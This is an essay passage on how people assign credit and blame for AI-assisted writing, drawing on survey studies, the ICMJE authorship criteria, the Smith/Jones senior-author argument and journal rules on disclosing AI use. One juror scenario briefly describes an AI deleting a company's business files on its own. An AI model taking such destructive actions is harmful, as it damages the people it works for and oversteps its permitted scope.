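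In the preprint *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, participants again gave the artist using the AI more credit for the achievement when the AI was personalised. They also regarded the artist as more of an author, with stronger commercial rights to the picture. But they did not find the picture more beautiful, and they were no more willing to call it "true art".

This makes it less likely that people gave more credit for personalised AI in the Robin results only because they liked its products better. If that were the reason, their opinion of the paintings should have improved too. People seem to judge what a person contributed separately from how good the result is, much as Bowman-Smart and Savulescu separate praise for an athlete from admiration for the performance. All the participants in the art studies were British, so the studies do not show whether the Chinese exception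 extends to pictures.

Wording also affects how people assign credit. After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that people who saw the AI as more humanlike divided credit and responsibility differently from those who did not. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how humanlike it seemed. Robin's story included the words "the LLM was able to produce the blog post", which make the software sound like the writer. Robin might have lost less credit if the story had said that Robin produced the post with an LLM.

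### AI help compared with human help

The Robin experiment compares AI help with no help, so it doesn't show whether people object to AI in particular. Robin might have lost just as much credit by paying a ghostwriter.

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) tested something similar by asking 602 people about a writer who gets a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants saw the writer as the novel's author and creator and held the writer responsible for it. Whether the help came from a person or an AI made no difference. That suggests that Robin was penalised for delegating the writing, and that the 2023 argument applies to ghostwriters as much as to chatbots. Generative AI would then differ from a ghostwriter mainly in that almost anyone can afford it.

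The responsibility finding is harder to reconcile with the four-country results. Formosa and colleagues found that the degree of help affects how responsible people think the author is, but people blamed Robin no less when an LLM did nearly all the writing. The two questions differ, however, because responsibility for a novel can mean having made it, while a person who made very little of a text can still be to blame for publishing it unchecked.

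In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 employees of their own large technology company about how much credit a helper deserves. Participants imagined writing something at work with either an AI system or a colleague. For each of 17 kinds of help, they rated authorship on a scale from −3 (you are the sole author) to +3 (your partner is the sole author). They gave an AI partner significantly less credit than a colleague for 11 of the 17. When the partner wrote half the text, for instance, the average rating was −0.67 for an AI and −0.16 for a colleague.

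Participants cared about the kind of help as well as the amount. They gave more credit for adding ideas or combining notes into a coherent text than for correcting grammar or improving the structure. They were also quite willing to treat software as an author. An AI asked to write the complete text scored 1.85 on average, close to the point on the scale where the AI is the primary author and the person receives only an acknowledgement. By that standard, Robin would hardly count as an author of the blog post.

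Both studies found that people give an AI helper less credit than a human helper, but they seem to disagree about whether the person being helped gets the difference. In the survey by He and colleagues the person does, but the scale guaranteed this, since every point taken from one partner went to the other. Formosa and colleagues asked about the author and the assistant separately, and the author got no more credit when the assistant was an AI. This design is better for detecting an achievement gap. If the AI gets less credit than a human assistant and the author gets no more, people are giving less credit in total for the same novel. The evidence is modest, because it depends partly on not finding a difference, but it is what one would expect if some of the credit belongs to nobody.

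Several employees thought that the person deserved more credit because a human had started the work, chosen the prompts or answered for the result. One wrote that deciding what to publish implies "some responsibility, and thus, some credit". Porsdam Mann and his co-authors reject that inference. The survey is limited because everyone worked for one company and almost a third developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. The questions were also about participants' own writing, which may have led them to favour themselves.

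### Fault among several parties

Participants in the Robin study rated only Robin. In court, several parties may be to blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidental harm among the victim, the AI's user, the company that offered the AI and the AI itself. Each juror judged two of four cases, and 36% of jurors put some fault on the AI in at least one.

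How often they blamed the AI depended heavily on the case. They did so in 37% of judgements about a case where it deleted business files, but in fewer than 10% of those about a man who passed an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems. The weight-loss case is the closest to those of Robin and Ines, because in all three someone passes on text they could have checked first. So the two experiments agree more than they first appear to. People rarely blame the software for text that someone chose to pass on, and blame it more readily when it acts by itself.

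In the weight-loss case, the jurors put most of the fault on the friend rather than the user. The friend, who had ignored the plan's advice to see a doctor, received 64% of it on average. Robin's experiment leaves out the reader's own conduct, so it could make users look more blameworthy than they would seem in practice.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault under American law, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had each assigned 10% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another spread it across the victim, company and user roughly in proportion to their shares, which raised the user's to 41%. The third raised the user's share to 45% and the victim's to 25%, and reduced the company's to 30%.

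The user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. Much of this came from spreading the AI's share proportionally, as the second juror did, and the rise exceeded the proportional amount in only 16. AI involvement can therefore move some fault away from the user, but only while jurors can blame the software, which American courts do not allow. The study had no version without AI, so it cannot show whether these users got less blame than people who had caused the same harm by other means.

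Unlike Epstein and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing AI systems as having minds. But they asked about the systems jurors used every day, not the one in the case.

### Public judgement and desert

The jurors' second answers are a good reason not to infer what people deserve directly from public opinion. The user's conduct was the same in both rounds. If 35% was the right share of fault for it, it is hard to see how the user could deserve 45% because the AI was no longer on the list. Courts have the practical problem that all of the fault must be assigned to someone, but this makes the percentages a poor measure of how badly anyone behaved.

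British participants blamed Robin more for using a standard LLM, while Chinese participants, if anything, blamed Robin slightly less. These judgments don't necessarily conflict, because what counts as reasonable care depends partly on what people in a place expect. A blogger is more at fault for not checking her posts if her readers all assume she has. On that view, public opinion helps make carelessness blameworthy, but someone who took care doesn't become careless because the public thinks so.

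Surveys are more useful for testing the intuitions behind the philosophical argument. The 2023 comment relies on readers agreeing that a person earns little credit for prompting and skimming, and the Robin results show that many people in three quite different countries do agree. This doesn't prove the intuition correct, but it makes it harder to dismiss as peculiar to academic philosophers.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 judgements from 261 people about six kinds of communication. When readers learned that an author had used AI, they generally thought the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, partly because they assumed that less effort had gone into the text. Readers who knew more about AI reacted less strongly. These reactions give a writer a reason not to mention that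 she used an LLM, even if she checked every line and may deserve nearly full credit.

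## Whether someone who has an AI write a paper is its author

Journals ask academics to report AI use as well as list the authors, so academics have to decide whether to mention an LLM every time they submit a paper. In medicine and bioethics, the widely accepted definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The committee wants to reserve authorship for people who both deserve credit for a paper and can take responsibility for it. If the credit–blame asymmetry is real, LLM users will often be able to take responsibility for a paper without deserving credit for it.

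### The ICMJE criteria

According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets all four of these conditions:

1. She contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. She drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. She approved the final version.
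4. She agreed to be accountable for all of it, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Journals should list as authors everyone who meets all four criteria and only acknowledge people who meet fewer. Raising money, generally supervising a research group or helping with the writing is not enough by itself, so a professor who only runs the laboratory or a ghostwriter who only writes the paper does not qualify.

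The committee says chatbots should not be authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Humans are responsible for everything they submit, and should carefully review and edit what an AI produces. They should disclose any AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and any use of AI to analyse data or make figures in the methods section. None of the four conditions limits how much of the text an AI may write.

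### The advice of 2023 and 2024

In their 2023 comment on credit and blame, Porsdam Mann and colleagues advised researchers to append their prompts and the LLM's outputs to their papers, and to acknowledge the LLM without listing it as an author. Such an appendix helps readers assign credit because they can see whether the main argument was in the prompt or first appeared in the output. It is less practical for a paper that took hundreds of exchanges.

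In 2024 Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and others published guidelines in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), the guidelines require authors to check AI-generated content and guarantee its accuracy, to each make a substantial intellectual contribution, and to acknowledge the LLM. Research Information's *“Ethical framework” to guide use of AI in research* adds that the guidelines include a standard acknowledgement template for researchers to use when they submit a paper.

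This advice is close to the ICMJE criteria and, like them, leaves open what counts as a substantial contribution. That ambiguity matters most when a researcher writes none of the text.

### Professor Smith and Professor Jones

In many sciences a paper has a senior author, who directs the project and vouches for the result, sometimes without writing a word of it. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, argue that someone who directs an LLM can be an author in the same way. (In May 2026 Oxford's research archive still listed the paper as a preprint, and no journal version seems to have appeared.)

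They imagine a Professor Smith, who asks her postdoc, Charlie, to draft a paper. She gives him the basic thesis, a rough structure and some citations. She carefully evaluates his draft and suggests improvements, which he makes. She then checks the argument and the references, makes sure the paper adds something to the field, and signs it as senior author alongside Charlie.

Professor Jones does the same things, except that her Charlie is an LLM. She submits the paper as its only author, with a statement of what she did and what the LLM did. Hurshman and colleagues suppose that the two professors may even give the same instructions, receive the same draft and offer the same criticisms. Their argument is then short:

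1. Smith is an author.
2. If Smith is an author, so is Jones.
3. Therefore Jones is an author.

The claim about Smith relies on the ICMJE criteria, which Hurshman and colleagues treat as both necessary and sufficient for authorship. The committee's instruction to list everyone who meets the criteria supports that reading. The step from Smith to Jones relies on the idea that authorship depends on what a person contributed, whoever or whatever assisted her. The preprint goes through the criteria for Smith, and the same answers apply to Jones.

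| Condition | What Jones did | When she would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Conception or design | Supplied the thesis, structure and key citations | If she had asked the LLM to find her a thesis |
| Drafting or critical review | Criticised the draft and had the LLM change it | If she had only skimmed it |
| Final approval | Approved the version she submitted | If someone else had submitted it without asking her |
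| Accountability | Put her name to all of it | If she refused to look into errors that readers reported |

Hurshman and colleagues apply the criteria to Smith using a 2019 wording, in which an author must draft the work or *revise* it critically. The current wording has "reviewing" instead, which fits Jones better because she never changes the text herself.

Hurshman and colleagues conclude that journals should either recognise Jones as an author or revise their criteria, which would probably cost many human senior authors their authorship too. They don't recommend writing papers as Jones does. A journal could discourage the practice for other reasons, but not on the ground that she isn't an author.

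### Objections to the analogy

Hurshman and colleagues argue that Smith can be an author even though she wrote nothing, because authorship in research is a technical notion, broader than the everyday one. A 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccine modelling in *Anaesthesia* had more than 15,000 co-authors, and a rule that every author must write would have hidden the work of thousands of people who collected and interpreted the data. They accept that other fields differ, since finding the words is a large part of what a poet does, and legal scholars generally assume that every author of a paper wrote some of it.

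This reply is convincing for a vaccine study, because its data would be valuable no matter who wrote them up. It is weaker for the papers that philosophers and many bioethicists write, where the argument is the research. If writing is a form of thinking, as Bietti and Bangerter hold, then whoever turns Smith's rough structure into a finished argument does much of the research. Bioethicists also have less of a tradition of senior authorship for such work. Hurshman and colleagues cite a count in which empirical bioethics papers averaged 2.97 authors and conceptual ones 1.35. Smith may still deserve to be an author of a conceptual paper, but the comparison with large medical teams is weaker support for that.

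Another objection is that Smith trains a junior colleague and Jones doesn't. If many professors did what Jones does, postdocs could lose the chance to co-author papers, or lose their jobs. Hurshman and colleagues share the worry and think it could justify protecting junior researchers, perhaps by discouraging LLM use. But they see mentorship as a benefit of working with Charlie, not as part of Smith's contribution to the paper. They add that researchers at poorer institutions often can't afford a postdoc, and an LLM might give them some of the same help.

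Errors are a more serious difficulty. Hurshman and colleagues cite a 2023 study of medical papers written by ChatGPT in which only 7% of the references were real and accurate, and 47% did not exist. They call the study somewhat outdated and note that later models with web search make far fewer such mistakes. Their main answer is that a user who doesn't check the text fails the condition of critical review and so isn't an author. They concede that pressure to publish may lead people to skip checking, and that relying on LLMs may erode the skills needed to check.

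That answer preserves the definition of an author, but it has the awkward result that the careless user, the person readers most want to hold to account, was never the paper's author. She can still deserve blame for submitting it, so blame must depend on something other than authorship.

Hurshman and colleagues answer Ostertag's objection about intention much as the 2024 AUTOGEN reply did, by appealing to Jones's endorsement of the draft. They admit that she is probably less of an author than someone who conceives and writes a paper alone, and say that she should disclose that she used the LLM to avoid misleading readers. But Smith didn't write her paper either, and the argument only requires Jones to be as much of an author as Smith.

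### Sole authorship

Their comparison shows a problem with how journals list authors. Smith and Jones did the same work, but Smith is the second and last author, after Charlie, while Jones is the sole author. Anyone who reads only the author list will think Jones did more. Hurshman and colleagues call this "rather unfair" to Smith and consider it a practical reason to list the LLM as an author, though they don't commit to that policy. In slides from December 2025, Earp answered "not right now" to the question of whether LLMs can be junior authors.

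In February 2026 four physicists tried a compromise by listing Kevin Weil of OpenAI as the fifth author of their paper "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett recount in the *Morning Star*. Listing him on that basis would not satisfy the ICMJE criteria, because he would have to qualify through his own contributions rather than the software's.

The unfairness to Smith also shows a limit of the argument, which supports only the claim that Jones is *an* author of her paper, as Smith is of hers. It doesn't show that Jones deserves credit for everything in the paper, as people usually assume a sole author does. If she and Smith did the same work, they deserve the same credit for it, and no human in Jones's case deserves whatever credit Charlie the postdoc earned in Smith's. That would be a positive responsibility gap, and a promotion committee would hide it by counting the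 paper as entirely Jones's.

Blame works the other way. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, observe that institutions don't usually hold lead researchers fully responsible for the misconduct of their staff. If Charlie the postdoc invents a reference, he can take much of the blame. An LLM can't take any, so Resnik and colleagues would hold the human user responsible, and they have argued elsewhere that it is reckless to use AI in research without reviewing its output. Hurshman and colleagues likewise think Jones probably has to check her draft more thoroughly than Smith does, and that this may make her contribution more authorial than Smith's. The extra checking does earn her credit for the paper's accuracy, but not for its argument.

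### A proof whose main ideas came from an AI

Jones starts with her own thesis, but a paper's main ideas can also come from an AI. On November 23, 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper that gives a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. As Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month, the three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

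The ICMJE wrote its criteria for medicine, but Hurshman and colleagues treat them as typical of the norms in many fields, so this case from theoretical computer science is a reasonable test. Khanna, Putterman and Song clearly meet the condition of critical review, since they checked and reworked the proof. They also approved the paper and can answer for it. They can do this better than many senior authors on clinical trials, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it.

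The three have a harder time meeting the criterion of conception and design. Choosing a famous open problem is a small contribution when the whole field already wanted it solved, and they say the main ideas weren't theirs. One could argue that verifying a proof is the mathematical equivalent of analysing data, or that simplifying it changes its design. Mathematicians value simpler proofs of known results, and a good simplification can deserve a paper of its own. But that would make them authors more of the simplification than of the discovery.

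So the senior-author argument doesn't automatically apply here. Smith's claim to authorship depends heavily on the thesis she gave Charlie. If Charlie had found the thesis, proved it and handed it to her to check and tidy up, few people would call her the senior author, though she might well be a co-author. On a strict reading of the criteria, the spanning-tree paper may have no eligible authors, since the humans did not conceive the work and the AI cannot be accountable for it.

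Resnik and colleagues discuss this "no eligible authors" problem and cite *Authorship schmauthorship*, a 2026 preprint by Earp, Guernon and Porsdam Mann, for it. They would require people to contribute more from the beginning. Failing that, a person could add something useful afterwards, such as an audit of the data or a repeat of the experiment. Requiring more involvement from the beginning is sensible for laboratory work, where human oversight along the way may catch a mistake that nobody could find later. It is harder to justify for a correct proof, which would be no better if people had done more to discover it.

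In *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, Ryan (2026) suggests a new type of article, the Research-Discovery Report. Scholars would claim authorship of the report but not of the discovery. They would explain how they got the result, submit their prompts and other records, and check whatever is easy to check. This revives the 2023 advice about appending prompts, and it would let Khanna, Putterman and Song take credit for what they did without appearing to claim the rest. It would slightly understate their contribution, since they also simplified the proof. But their own short statement about the AI, in an ordinary paper, already does most of what Ryan wants.

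### Authorship without accountability

Other scholars would change what authorship requires. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, excludes AI authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. In response, Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that they can't, but argues that human authors don't really have to either. In a large medical study, no one understands every part well enough to vouch for it. Levy thinks ethicists will have to drop responsibility as a criterion or rethink its role, and that keeping it to exclude AIs would require substantial changes to current practice.

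Levy is right about large studies, but the ICMJE condition is a little weaker than the one he attacks. It requires authors to ensure that someone investigates problems, which a doctor can do without understanding the statistics. Hurshman and colleagues add that Jones has no human colleague to share the task with, so she may have to vouch for everything herself. If Levy's view prevailed, her LLM might qualify as a co-author, which would remove the unfairness to Smith but would not give readers anyone new to hold to account.

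In July 2026 the philosopher Udo Schuklenk, an editor of the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, proposed that journals keep accountability but give authorship less weight. He argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources real, and who faces professional consequences if they aren't. He thinks editors shouldn't concern themselves with who wrote the sentences, and couldn't find out anyway, because detection software is unreliable and often mistakes the prose of non-native English speakers for AI text. Universities and funders that care about credit can, in his view, investigate it themselves.

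Schuklenk is answering "Brian Earp and colleagues", who invited commentaries on authorship and generative AI. He doesn't name their article or the other authors. The article may be *Authorship schmauthorship*, in which case he is also answering Porsdam Mann. Schuklenk grants that they may be right to want authorship split into its parts, with different criteria for different kinds of work, but he regards their worry about "authorless" papers as a pseudo-problem for editors.

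His proposal fits the credit–blame asymmetry well, because it bases blame on submitting the paper and treats credit separately. It also covers the careless user, who is not an author under the senior-author argument but would still be the guarantor. It is closer to the ICMJE's position than it might seem, since the committee already tells editors not to decide who qualifies as an author. The main disagreement is over disclosure, which the ICMJE wants journals to require and Schuklenk thinks they cannot verify.

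A guarantor is useful only if the journal knows who that person is. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* had to retract an article that month after a paper in *Bioethics* exposed the article's fake references, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026). The scholar who alerted the blog pointed out that the author had submitted the article from a Yahoo email address. Under Schuklenk's scheme, editors could stop asking how a paper was written, but they might have to look more closely at who submitted it.

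### Whether authors disclose AI use

Most journals with AI rules require disclosure. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (2026) found that 84 of 100 journals mentioned AI in their instructions. Of these, 79 required authors to disclose AI use. Seventy-eight barred AI authors, and the other six took no position. Sixty-four allowed authors to write manuscripts with AI, but 38 prohibited using it to generate content and only 22 expressly permitted that. Jones could therefore meet all four ICMJE criteria and still break many journals' rules, depending on whether they regard a complete first draft as writing or as content.

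Few authors seem to comply. In January 2026 Avi Staiman wrote on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that only a "negligible percentage" disclose their use of AI, and in February he argued that the current rules are leading authors to hide it. Schuklenk describes authors who send his journal two or three full-length manuscripts a week. Some admit to drafting with AI, some admit to only part of it, and others don't admit to it at all. These are the impressions of people who handle manuscripts, not measurements. But one would expect authors to hide their use of AI if they lose credit by disclosing it and editors can't detect it when they don't.

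*Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn, Kaebnick and a fourth author, 2025) would drop the requirement to disclose help with writing. That is reasonable when an LLM has corrected the grammar of an argument the author worked out herself, because knowing this would hardly change readers' view of her contribution. It is much less reasonable for Jones, whose readers would assume, without disclosure, that she had developed the argument in detail. Hosseini also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Resnik and Pennock, which asks for disclosure of substantial and deliberate uses of AI, including having an AI write text.

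A rule like this would require authors to report what an AI contributed to the argument, evidence or drafting, but not to spelling or polish. It would be no easier to enforce, but authors who followed it would no longer have to make the same disclosure for minor corrections as for a thesis taken from an AI.
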